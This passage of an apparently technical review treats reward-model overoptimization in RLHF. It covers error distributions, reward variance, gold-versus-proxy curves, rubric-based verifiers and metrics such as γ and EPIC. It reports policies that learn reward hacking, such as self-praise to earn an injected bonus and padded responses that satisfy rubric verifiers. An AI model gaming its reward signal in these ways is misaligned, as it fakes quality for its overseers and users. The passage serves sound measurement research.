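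These theorems show what could happen, but there are reasons to doubt that it happens often. Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model with Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, and found that the scores were approximately normally distributed. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. A policy that used the highest-scoring one 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats and gain only about 0.02 points. But the search covered a tiny fraction of possible sequences, and the team tested only two reward models.

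Training may also fail to find the overrated responses. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses policy gradient methods, which include PPO. It proves for a simplified policy that wrong scores on sufficiently improbable responses have a negligible effect over a fixed training time. How improbable the responses must be depends on the size of the error and the length of training, so the result gives less protection in long runs.

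### Errors that depend on quality

The assumption that errors are independent of response quality is less plausible than the assumption that they are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues found light tails, but Gao and colleagues had observed gold reward falling under optimization, which would not happen if errors were both light-tailed and independent. Kwa and colleagues think this probably happened because the size or direction of the error depends on the quality of the response.

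Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. Gold scores have a standard normal distribution. The reward model scores responses perfectly if their gold scores are outside the range from −1 to 1, and adds normal noise with a standard deviation of 2 to the rest. A very high proxy score is then much more likely to come from a response within that range and a large error than from an excellent response, so as the selection threshold rises, almost every selected response is from within the range. Kwa and colleagues state that the average gold score of selected responses tends to 0. The calculation gives 1, because responses at the upper edge of the range need a slightly smaller error to pass the threshold, but the gain is still limited. This reward model is about 70% accurate on random pairs. If the noise were normal and independent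 of the gold score, a reward model with the same accuracy would let the average gold score rise without limit.

For problems with right and wrong answers, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, derive when this kind of dependence reverses the benefit of selection. Best-of-$n$ succeeds if the highest-scoring correct response beats the highest-scoring incorrect one. Let the scores of correct responses be normal with mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$, and those of incorrect responses normal with $\mu_w$ and $\sigma_w$. A random correct response outscores a random incorrect one with probability

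$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_c - \mu_w}{\sqrt{\sigma_c^2 + \sigma_w^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Best-of-2 beats a single draw exactly when this probability is above one half, so pairwise accuracy decides what happens at the start.

At large $n$ the spread decides. The highest of $n$ scores grows roughly as $\mu + \sigma\sqrt{2 \log n}$, so the group with the larger standard deviation eventually wins, whatever the means. If correct responses have the higher mean and incorrect ones the larger spread, selection first helps and then hurts. The two maxima are level at about

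$$n^\star = \exp\!\left(\frac{(\mu_c - \mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w - \sigma_c)^2}\right).$$

The four reward models below are invented. In each, correct responses score 1 point higher on average than incorrect ones, and the variances of the two groups' scores add up to 2, so all four models have a pairwise accuracy of 76%.

| Spread of correct responses ($\sigma_c$) | Spread of incorrect responses ($\sigma_w$) | Pairwise accuracy | Incorrect responses catch up at |
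|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 76% | Never |
| 0.90 | 1.09 | 76% | $n \approx$ 900,000 |
| 0.80 | 1.17 | 76% | $n \approx$ 42 |
| 0.70 | 1.23 | 76% | $n \approx$ 6 |

The formula is an approximation and is unreliable for very small $n$, so the last figure is rough. At the sample sizes people use, the second reward model is as safe as the first, but the other two are less safe.

Yano and colleagues also used six reward models from the upper part of the RewardBench 2 leaderboard to score responses to mathematics and coding problems. Correct responses scored higher on average, but the scores of incorrect responses often varied more. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes a response that scored in the 99.8th percentile even though its answer was wrong and did not follow the required format. The response was long and included several steps of mathematical reasoning.

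### Scores too close together to learn from

The last argument applies even to a reward model that ranks every pair correctly. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but policy gradient methods learn from the differences between them. For one prompt, and leaving out the KL penalty, the direction in which training changes the policy's parameters $\theta$ is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[(r(x,y) - \bar r(x))\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big],$$

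where $\bar r(x)$ is the average score of the policy's responses to that prompt. If all the responses that the policy is likely to write have nearly the same score, every term is close to zero and the policy hardly changes.

Razin and colleagues measure the spread by reward variance, the variance of the scores across the policy's own responses to a prompt. They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to the variance to the power $-1/3$. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, this minimum time is 10 times longer. The bound applies to both the gold reward and the proxy.

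A second theorem compares two extreme reward models. One is perfectly accurate but gives almost the same score to every likely response, and can take arbitrarily long to improve the policy. The other gives one good response a much higher score than all the others and ranks nearly all the remaining pairs wrongly, yet improves the policy quickly. For the five responses above, a reward model that ranks them A, E, D, C, B gets only four of the ten pairs right, but training against it would still push the policy towards A if A's score were high enough.

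Reward variance also depends on the policy. If a reward model gives a high score to one particular response and the same low score to all others, a policy that sometimes writes that response can learn from it, but one that almost never does will almost always get the same score and have little to learn from. A third theorem shows that, as a result, the better of two reward models for one starting policy can be the worse one for another, even if the two policies start with the same average quality. The second and third theorems assume a policy with a separate adjustable parameter for every response, and all three assume exact gradients, which are impossible to compute for a real language model.

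To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained a Pythia-2.8B policy with RLOO, a policy gradient method. They used another reward model, ArmoRM, as the gold signal. They trained five proxy reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. They made a sixth by compressing the gold scores without changing their order, and put all the scores on a common scale.

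| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on 100% policy responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Compressed gold scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold scores | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Training with the compressed scores raised gold reward much more slowly than training with less accurate proxies. In the first couple of passes through the data, training with one proxy even worked better than training with the gold scores. After one pass, the gain in gold reward had a Pearson correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

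The contrast between variance and accuracy depends on the compressed model. Reward variance and accuracy on the policy's responses rank the five trained proxies in the same order, so those five cannot show which one matters. Razin and colleagues acknowledge that the negative correlation for accuracy reflects their choice of reward models. The experiment confirms that a perfectly accurate reward model can train a policy slowly, but a developer is unlikely to encounter one that was deliberately compressed.

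Another experiment used four public reward models and several starting policies from the Pythia and Llama families. Which reward model produced the best policy depended on the starting policy. RM-Gemma-2B was the least accurate of the four on RewardBench but had the highest reward variance for every policy. This high variance led to the largest rise in proxy reward, but gold reward did not rise as much because the reward model was inaccurate.

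The theory is about how quickly training raises reward, and the advantage of a high-variance proxy may be temporary. When Razin and colleagues trained for longer, gold reward levelled off sooner when they optimized the proxies than when they optimized the gold scores, and it could then fall. More accurate reward models also tended to reach a given gold reward at a lower KL divergence. The theory matters most for short runs, which are common in RLHF because developers stop after a few passes to avoid reward hacking.

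Shang and colleagues show that even a wrong ranking can help policy gradient training. In one simulation, the best response had a gold score of 1, a mediocre one had 0.8, and all the others had −1. When the best response was initially much less likely than the mediocre one, training on the gold scores first concentrated the policy on the mediocre response and then stalled there. When they changed the mediocre response's score to −1, the policy moved directly to the best one. This change would count as an error when measuring accuracy, and they propose variants of accuracy that do not penalize mistakes unlikely to do harm.

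None of this applies to best-of-$n$, because compressing the scores leaves their order unchanged and so it selects the same response. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is optimal for best-of-$n$, whatever its reward variance.

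## Measuring gold reward as optimization against the reward model increases

Since many kinds of error can matter, the most direct way to measure exploitability is to optimize a policy against the proxy reward model, score its responses at regular intervals with both the proxy and a gold signal, and plot the two averages against optimization pressure. The proxy curve normally keeps rising. The gold curve shows how much of that rise reflects real improvement, where the improvement stops, and how fast quality falls afterwards.

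### A gold reward model that labels the training data

Gao and colleagues set the pattern for this experiment in 2022. Their gold signal was a 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, an early instruction-following system from OpenAI. They used a policy to generate pairs of responses to the same instructions and labelled the response with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept another 10,000 for validation. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using best-of-$n$ and, separately, PPO without a KL penalty.

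Because the gold model produced every training label, any gap between the two curves comes from the proxy's failure to learn the gold model's preferences. The labels also had no noise, whereas human annotators typically agree on only 60 to 75% of pairs. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt the experiment with openly available models and ran it with clean labels and with 25% of the labels flipped. Gold reward again rose and then fell under optimization against a single reward model.

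### The fitted curves and their peaks

Gao and colleagues describe the gold curve as a function of $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$. They use the square root because KL divergence behaves like a squared distance. With gold reward set to zero at the start, the curves that fitted best were

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

with separate values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for each method. A larger $\alpha$ means a steeper initial gain, and a larger $\beta$ means that the curve bends down sooner.

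The peak is where the slope is zero. For best-of-$n$, the slope is $\alpha - 2\beta d$, so the peak is at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$. For reinforcement learning, the slope is $\alpha - \beta \log d - \beta$, so the peak is at $\log d = \alpha/\beta - 1$. Putting these values into the curves gives the height of each peak.

| | Best-of-$n$ | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the peak | $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ | $d = \exp(\alpha/\beta - 1)$ |
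| Gold reward at the peak | $\alpha^2/(4\beta)$ | $\beta \exp(\alpha/\beta - 1)$ |
| Gold reward back at its starting level | $d = \alpha/\beta$ | $d = \exp(\alpha/\beta)$ |

In best-of-$n$, gold reward falls back to its starting value at four times the KL divergence at its peak. In reinforcement learning, this happens at about 7.4 times the divergence at its peak, so the decline is more gradual.

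A peak can be hard to observe, as some invented coefficients illustrate. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, best-of-$n$ peaks at 6.25 nats, or about 1,400 responses per prompt. With $\beta = 0.1$, the peak moves to 25 nats, which would take around 200 billion responses per prompt. A best-of-$n$ curve that never falls may therefore only mean that the experiment stopped too early. For reinforcement learning, the peak's position depends exponentially on $\alpha/\beta$. If $\alpha = 1$, lowering $\beta$ from 0.30 to 0.25 moves the peak from about 106 nats to about 403, so a small error in the fit can cause a large error in the predicted peak.

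Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$ and only then ran the experiment up to $n = 60{,}000$, where the formula predicted gold reward well. Their formula for reinforcement learning is less well supported. Its slope is infinite at $d = 0$, so it can't hold very close to the starting policy, but the alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated worse. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy curves. Summaries such as the degree of overoptimization, $\gamma$, reduce a pair of fitted curves to one number and have the same weaknesses as the fits.

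### What proxy size and data do to the curve

Larger proxy reward models gave higher gold reward and less overoptimization. In best-of-$n$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ both changed smoothly, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of parameters, and $\beta$ fell as the proxies grew. In reinforcement learning, a single value of $\alpha$ fitted all sizes, so size affected only $\beta$.

Gao and colleagues interpret $\beta$ as mostly reflecting the proxy's failures on responses unlike its training data. Dai, Chen and colleagues offer some support for this in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025). They collected responses from throughout training and separated out those containing a token to which a language model fitted to the reward model's training data gave almost no probability in context. The proxy agreed with the gold model on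 75.9% of pairs without such tokens, about the same rate as on its test set, but on only 58.1% of pairs with them. Responses containing these tokens became more common as training went on.

The effect of data was less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, Gao and colleagues' proxies barely beat chance, whatever their size. Beyond that, more data raised gold reward and reduced overoptimization. Training on 8,000 different comparisons helped, but going through the same 2,000 four times did not. They also found weak evidence that two proxies with the same validation loss withstand optimization equally well, however they reached that loss. If that held generally, a fixed test set would be enough to compare robustness, at least among proxies that learned from the same gold model.

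They found no clean formula for how the coefficients depend on data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose that the achievable gold gain grows as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the limit on KL divergence. The reasoning treats gold scores as independent draws from a normal distribution. $M$ comparisons carry information about at most $2M$ responses, and the best of $2M$ normal draws lies about $\sqrt{2 \log 2M}$ standard deviations above the mean. However far the policy moves, the data cannot help it find anything better than that. A separate argument limits the gain to $\sqrt{2K}$ standard deviations. The two limits suggest a KL budget that grows with $\log M$, so ten times as many comparisons would justify only about 2.3 more nats.

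Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The law explained 97 to 99% of the variation in gold reward. They optimized with best-of-$n$ and with a method that directly reweights the starting policy's responses, so the budget may not carry over to PPO. The formula describes the achievable gain and does not predict how far gold reward falls when a policy exceeds the budget.

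### Experimental choices that change the curve

KL distances are not directly comparable across optimizers, because reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ for a similar gain. Each update starts from a policy that has already changed, and Gao and colleagues found that the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Coste and colleagues' best-of-$n$ runs ended at 8.4 nats, while some of their PPO runs went beyond 150. So if gold reward peaks at 6 nats under best-of-$n$ and at 100 under PPO, that does not show that PPO is safer.

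Plotting gold reward against proxy reward makes the methods easier to compare. Plotted this way, Gao and colleagues' two sets of curves looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between proxy and gold reward and reached a higher peak gold reward. Even variants of one algorithm can differ in gold reward at the same KL divergence. When Dai and colleagues changed PPO to avoid responses unlike the reward model's training data, gold reward kept rising at divergences where PPO with an ordinary KL penalty had already overoptimized.

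A KL penalty can hide a peak in gold reward. In Gao and colleagues' runs, gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, so the penalty acted like early stopping. It also raised the proxy score at a given divergence without raising the gold score. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. Coste and colleagues found that a penalty of 0.2 eliminated overoptimization of a single reward model but lowered gold reward considerably. A flat or rising gold curve from a run with a strong penalty is therefore weak evidence that the reward model is robust.

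Training for the same number of steps does not guarantee equal optimization pressure either. Coste and colleagues doubled the number of PPO steps for their largest proxies because the policy improved more slowly against them. Policy size mattered less in the one comparison that Gao and colleagues made. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimization than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence for both.

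The gold score on a single prompt is too noisy to show the trend, and only the average over many prompts gives a smooth curve. Gao and colleagues print the responses that best-of-$n$ selected for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" At $n = 10$ the answer was a sponge, which had a gold score of 0.48. At $n = 100$ it was a tornado, which scored −0.34, and at $n = 30{,}000$ it was a pothole, which scored 0.55.

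Training runs also differ by chance. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) used eight random seeds for most settings and scored responses to 2,000 unseen instructions every 300 steps of a 6,000-step run. They grouped the results by KL divergence before averaging, because different runs reach the same divergence at different times. The groups at the highest divergence therefore contain only the runs that moved furthest. Evaluating less often saves compute but can miss a short peak in gold score. The highest measured gold score also tends to overestimate the quality of the checkpoint that achieved it.

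An average can hide errors among the highest-scoring responses, so Wolf and colleagues also compared the whole distributions of proxy and gold scores. They repeated RLHF four times, each time collecting new labels on the latest policy's responses and retraining the reward model. The gap between the average scores narrowed from round to round, but in every round the difference between the distributions still grew at high divergence.

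### What can serve as gold in open-ended tasks

A program usually cannot check medical advice or an essay, and collecting human judgements at every checkpoint is expensive. A large reward model is cheaper, though Dai and colleagues caution that models judge more consistently than people do. Language models can also act as judges, and using several from different developers makes the result depend less on the quirks of any one model.

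Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues used such a panel in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026). In rubric-based training, each prompt comes with a list of weighted criteria, such as "lists at least three symptoms". A language model called the verifier decides which criteria a response meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. The team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions with either a weak verifier (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). The gold signal was the unanimous verdict of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which applied the same rubrics to the same responses but played no part in training.

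Under the weak verifier, proxy reward rose sharply and was highest at or near the end of training. The panel's score on medical questions rose from 0.25 to 0.38 and then fell to 0.36. On science questions, it rose from 0.30 to 0.36 and then fell to 0.35. Under the strong verifier, the proxy and panel scores stayed close together.

Mahmoud and colleagues also measured an exploitation rate. They took the criteria that the verifier credited at one checkpoint but not at the previous one, and calculated the weighted share that all three panel judges rejected.

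| Training verifier and subject | Agreement with the panel before training | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, medical | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini, science | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medical | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B, science | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed a similar rise on medical questions under the weak verifier. Part of the rise may be harmless, because a noisy verifier changes some verdicts between checkpoints even if the policy does not change, and these changes make up more of the new credits once real improvement slows. The panel's falling score is therefore better evidence of harm. The policy trained against the weak verifier also declined on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with physician-written rubrics, where its score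 rose from 0.214 to 0.293 and then fell to 0.277. The other policy finished at 0.316. However, each setting had only one training run.

Whether the panel can be treated as gold depends on how well it agrees with people. Medical and science experts had marked about 3,200 response-criterion pairs in each subject as pass or fail. Mahmoud and colleagues measure agreement with these labels using macro-F1, which gives passes and fails equal weight and is 100 for perfect agreement. The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3, similar to the agreement between human graders on comparable tasks. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 on medical and 74.5 on science questions. GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2 and 80.1, about the same as the panel.

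On this test, the panel grades no better than the strong verifier, so the verifier is not necessarily wrong when they disagree. The experts had also marked responses from older GPT-4 models, which had not been optimized against a verifier. The comparison is therefore another measure of accuracy on fixed data, and it doesn't show how well the panel judges the unusual responses that optimization produces.

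The result also depends on what the judges are asked. On medical questions, rubric-based judging favoured the policy trained with the strong verifier over the starting policy for 85.8% of prompts. When the same three models judged overall quality without the rubric, they preferred the starting policy for 78.4% of prompts. Training had almost tripled the length of responses, and the judges rated the trained policy's responses more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded responses for including something, so the policy gained little reward by leaving anything out.

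Judging without a rubric was still not neutral, though, because the judges were instructed to count false claims and to prefer a shorter, accurate answer to a long list containing several errors. That may well be the right standard for medical advice, but it penalises the kind of response that training had encouraged.

### When gold and proxy share blind spots

The main objection to all these experiments is that the gold signal may overrate the same responses as the proxy. Suppose the proxy score is $q + s + e$, where $q$ is real quality, $s$ is an error that both scorers make, and $e$ is the proxy's own error. The gold score is then $q + s$, and the gap between the curves is $e$. If the policy learns to exploit $s$, both curves rise and the result looks like an improvement, even if $q$ has not increased.

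Gao and colleagues' design is prone to this problem because the proxy learns the gold model's biases from its labels. On the riddle about holes and water, for example, the gold model scored the pothole answer above the sponge answer. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup covers only the mismatch between the reward model and its labels, not the mismatch between the labels and what people want. Researchers can still use it to find which proxies learn a given set of preferences robustly, but not to show that optimizing a proxy is safe for users.

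Using a panel of judges from several developers removes errors peculiar to one developer's models, but not errors common to language models. Mahmoud and colleagues found that the weak verifier wrongly credited about seven times as many criteria as the strong one, yet the two made the same kinds of mistake, such as accepting an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion, in nearly the same proportions. The panel may make some of these mistakes too, and Mahmoud and colleagues do not rule this out. Even a small sample of expert labels on responses from late in training would test this directly.

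Another approach is to add a flaw on purpose. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) started with an ordinary judge's score and added a bonus of 0.5 whenever a response had a chosen feature, such as praise for itself. They used the score without the bonus as the gold reward. The judge's other biases affect both scores, so the scores differ only by the bonus, and the experimenters can see when the policy starts to exploit it. The policy did so in six of eight settings, starting between step 68 and step 478. It never exploited the bonus in the other two, so a gold curve that shows no exploitation does not prove that a reward model has no serious flaw.

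The same study shows that the worry about shared blind spots is realistic. A policy that had learned to praise itself scored 23.7 on a test of instruction following, while a policy trained without the bonus scored 33.3. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares whole responses, the self-praising policy scored higher, 10.5 to 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that the Arena-Hard judge rewards some of the same features that the policy had learned to exploit.

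## Single-number scores for overoptimization

Reward curves are hard to compare once an experiment covers a dozen reward models, so researchers reduce each set of curves to a score. The simplest scores use only the gold reward of the optimized policy's responses. Here $G(p)$ is the gain in gold reward at optimization pressure $p$, so $G(0) = 0$, and $P$ is the highest pressure in the experiment.

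### Peaks, drops and budgets

Peak gold reward is the maximum of $G(p)$. It shows how good a policy the reward model can produce if optimization stops at the right point, and any decline after that point doesn't affect it. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), which introduced the PPE benchmark, calculates this score from best-of-$n$ curves and describes it as "relatively agnostic to over-optimization". The paper also reports the average squared error between the true score of the selected response and that of the best response available, which rises if selection gets worse. A developer without a gold signal can't locate the peak, so their final policy may be worse than peak gold reward suggests.

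The pressure at the peak is the value of $p$ where $G$ is highest. A late peak usually means a policy can safely be optimized further, but a nearly useless reward model can also peak late. If gold reward is still rising at $P$, the experiment gives only a lower bound on the pressure at the peak. The score is specific to one optimizer because KL divergences are not comparable across optimizers.

The fall from the peak is the maximum of $G$ minus $G(P)$. It is zero for any reward model whose gold curve never declines, including one that gives every response the same score. It also depends on where the experiment stops, so it is comparable only between runs with the same $P$. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early RLHF study, ran best-of-$n$ with up to 2,048 samples against both learned reward models and ROUGE, a formula that counts words shared with a reference summary.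 Selection by ROUGE gave clearly worse summaries, and their quality also fell much faster under strong selection. The choice of single-number score hardly matters when the difference is that large, but it does matter when comparing reward models of similar quality.

Gold reward at a fixed budget is $G(b)$ for a chosen pressure $b$. It is the most practical score if $b$ matches the planned use. For example, a developer who will pick the best of 16 responses needs the result at 16. But the ranking of reward models can change with $b$, so the ranking at 16 may not hold at 1,000.

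Training steps before decline is the number of updates before gold reward starts to fall. It depends heavily on the optimizer, because a lower learning rate delays the decline even if the reward model is unchanged. A reward model with low reward variance may also score well only because the policy learns slowly. Gold reward fluctuates between evaluations, so the score needs a rule for what counts as a decline. One reasonable rule requires a drop that exceeds the variation between random seeds and persists over several evaluations.

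Scores that refer to a peak or a decline work best when gold reward rises and then falls. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) lists other shapes the reward curve can take, including steady improvement, immediate decline, and a decline followed by improvement. If gold reward declines immediately, the peak is at the starting policy. If it declines and then recovers, the number of steps before decline is small even though the final policy may be good.

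### The degree of overoptimization, γ

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, proposed a score that uses the whole curve. They fit Gao and colleagues' best-of-$n$ formula to two curves, $f$ and $g$, with $x = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$ on the horizontal axis, and define the degree of overoptimization as

$$\gamma = \frac{\int_0^k |f(x) - g(x)|\, dx}{\int_0^k f(x)\, dx}.$$

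A value of 0 means that the curves coincide, and higher values are worse.

In the paper, $f$ appears to be the gold reward when the gold model selects the response, and $g$ the gold reward when the proxy selects it. The paper calls them the curves for the gold model and the proxy, which could suggest that $g$ plots the proxy's own scores, but its appendix puts the gold reward of the selected response on the vertical axis. The published values also fit this reading. The reward model that serves as gold has a $\gamma$ of 0, and the weakest proxies have values close to 1, as they would if their choices were no better than random. This reading also makes $\gamma$ independent of the scale of the proxy's scores, since best-of-$n$ depends only on their order.

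On this reading, if $g$ never exceeds $f$, $\gamma$ is 1 minus the ratio of the two areas. This equals 1 minus a weighted average of the normalised drop ratio over all pressures, with more weight where the gold model's gain is large. $\gamma$ does not measure the gap between proxy reward and gold reward. The name is slightly misleading, because $\gamma$ is high for any reward model that selects poorly, even if gold reward never falls. Wen and colleagues use the same name for a different quantity, the share of the proxy gain that is real, for which higher is better.

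Kim and colleagues describe the upper limit $k$ as the largest KL divergence, but the horizontal axis is the square root of the KL divergence. Their experiment went up to 1,024 samples per prompt, where the divergence is 5.93 nats and its square root is 2.44. Only 2.44 makes sense as the limit, because 5.93 on the square-root axis would correspond to about 5 quadrillion samples per prompt.

An exploitable proxy and a weak one can have the same $\gamma$. As an invented example, suppose selection by the gold model gives the curve $f(x) = x(1 - 0.1x)$ up to $x = 2.4$, or about 860 samples. The exploitable proxy gives $g(x) = x(1 - 0.3x)$, and the weak proxy gives 0.619 times the gold model's gain at every pressure. The area under $f$ is 2.42. For the exploitable proxy, the area between the curves is $\int_0^{2.4} 0.2x^2\,dx = 0.92$, so $\gamma = 0.92/2.42 = 0.38$. For the weak proxy, $\gamma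 = 1 - 0.619 = 0.38$.

| Score | Exploitable proxy, $x(1-0.3x)$ | Weak proxy, $0.619\,x(1-0.1x)$ |
|---|---|---|
| $\gamma$ | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Peak gold reward | 0.83 | At least 1.13 |
| Pressure at the peak | $x \approx 1.67$ (best-of-43) | Beyond $x = 2.4$ |
| Fall from the peak | 0.16 | 0 |
| Gold reward at $x = 1$ (best-of-6) | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Gold reward at $x = 2.4$ (best-of-860) | 0.67 | 1.13 |

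The exploitable proxy is better up to about best-of-34, and the weak one is better beyond that, but a developer who saw only $\gamma$ would think them equal. The integration limit also matters. Integrating the same formulas up to 5.93 would leave $\gamma$ at 0.38 for the weak proxy but raise it to 1.31 for the exploitable one.

### How well γ predicted policy quality

Kim and colleagues measured $\gamma$ for 14 open reward models, nine that score whole solutions and five process reward models. Two policies, MetaMATH-Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each wrote 1,024 solutions to each of the 500 high-school mathematics problems in MATH500. The team calculated $\gamma$ once with the strongest of the 14 reward models as the gold signal and once with the correctness of the final answer. Scoring all the solutions takes over 500,000 inferences per reward model. Kim and colleagues consider this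 too much computation for routine use and propose $\gamma$ mainly as a way to check benchmarks that need less.

They then compared $\gamma$ with the results of best-of-64 sampling and PPO. $\gamma$ was closely related to the best-of-64 results on the same problems, but this is weak evidence because $\gamma$ comes from the same kind of curve that the best-of-64 result lies on. PPO is a harder test. Higher $\gamma$ went with worse PPO policies, and a linear fit on $\gamma$ accounted for more than 70% of the variation in their scores ($r^2 > 0.7$). The PPO runs covered only ten of the reward models for the first policy and nine for the second, and all of them used a KL penalty.

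The paper lists the individual results, so we can check whether $\gamma$ predicts the PPO outcome better than a simpler score does. The table gives each score's $r^2$ with the PPO outcome on MATH500, calculated from those results.

| Predictor | MetaMATH-Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| $\gamma$, from checked answers | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Best-of-64 accuracy | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| $\gamma$, without the two worst reward models | 0.59 | 0.57 |
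| Best-of-64 accuracy, without the same two | 0.54 | 0.47 |

$\gamma$ is slightly ahead each time, but nine or ten reward models are too few to establish such a small advantage. Best-of-64 accuracy, which is gold reward at a fixed budget, needs only one-sixteenth as many scored solutions. Much of the correlation comes from two very weak reward models that any sensible test would reject.

The PPO scores are close together, ranging from 26.0 to 30.2% correct for one policy and from 25.2 to 29.4% for the other. With 500 problems, the standard error of each score is about 2 points, although some of this error cancels when scores are compared because every policy answers the same problems. ArmoRM and Eurus-RM have nearly equal $\gamma$ on the first policy (0.78 and 0.80) and led to PPO scores of 27.2 and 29.2%, but it is unclear whether this difference in scores is real.

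The two versions of $\gamma$ are not always independent evidence. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the value from checked answers is 1.76 times the value from the gold model for 12 of the 13 reward models other than the gold model, a constant ratio that two independent measurements would be unlikely to produce.

Kim and colleagues also warn against designing a benchmark solely to match $\gamma$. Of the 16 benchmark designs they tried, one had an $r^2$ close to 0.9 with $\gamma$ but only 0.74 with PPO, while another exceeded 0.83 with PPO. They suggest that the optimizer and its settings affect how useful $\gamma$ is.

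### Distances between reward functions

Another approach compares the learned reward with the true reward without optimizing anything. It comes from general reinforcement learning, where an agent moves between states by taking actions, and a reward function $R(s, a, s')$ gives the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ and reaching state $s'$.

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave et al., 2020) argues that a bad reward function can still produce a good policy if its mistakes don't matter in the test environment. For example, a user may prefer state A to B and B to C, while the learned reward ranks A first but C above B. The agent still goes to A and passes the test. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the worst option. The same objection applies to every score taken from an overoptimization curve, since the curve depends on one policy and one set of prompts.

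Their alternative is the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) distance. It first removes potential shaping, a change to the reward of the form $\delta\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, where $\Phi$ assigns a number to each state and $\delta$ is the discount factor, which reduces the weight of later rewards. These terms cancel along a path, so they never change which policy is optimal. EPIC then takes the correlation $\rho$ between the two adjusted reward functions over a chosen set of transitions, called the coverage distribution, and converts it to a distance:

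$$D_{\text{EPIC}} = \sqrt{\frac{1 - \rho}{2}}.$$

The distance is 0 if the adjusted rewards agree up to scale, about 0.71 if they are uncorrelated, and 1 if they are opposites.

A typical reward model gives one score to a complete response, which makes EPIC simple to calculate. If the prompt is the state and the response is the action, removing potential shaping amounts to subtracting each prompt's average score. EPIC then depends only on the correlation between the resulting proxy and gold scores over a distribution of responses, called the coverage distribution. In the earlier model with independent normal errors, a reward model with 75% accuracy has a correlation of 0.71 and an EPIC distance of 0.38. Like accuracy, EPIC can miss errors on responses that are rare in the coverage distribution.

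Gleave and colleagues do prove a bound on the harm. Let $K$ be a number large enough that the two optimal policies never produce any transition more than $K$ times as often as the coverage distribution does. The loss from optimizing the learned reward is then at most

$$\frac{16\,K\,\|R\|_2\, D_{\text{EPIC}}}{1 - \delta},$$

where $\|R\|_2$ is the root-mean-square size of the true reward. The bound is loose. If every true reward is $+1$ or $-1$, $\delta$ is 0.95, $K$ is 1 and the distance is 0.1, the loss is at most 32. The largest loss possible in any case is 40. For a language model $K$ would be enormous, because an optimal policy may always write a response that the coverage distribution almost never contains.

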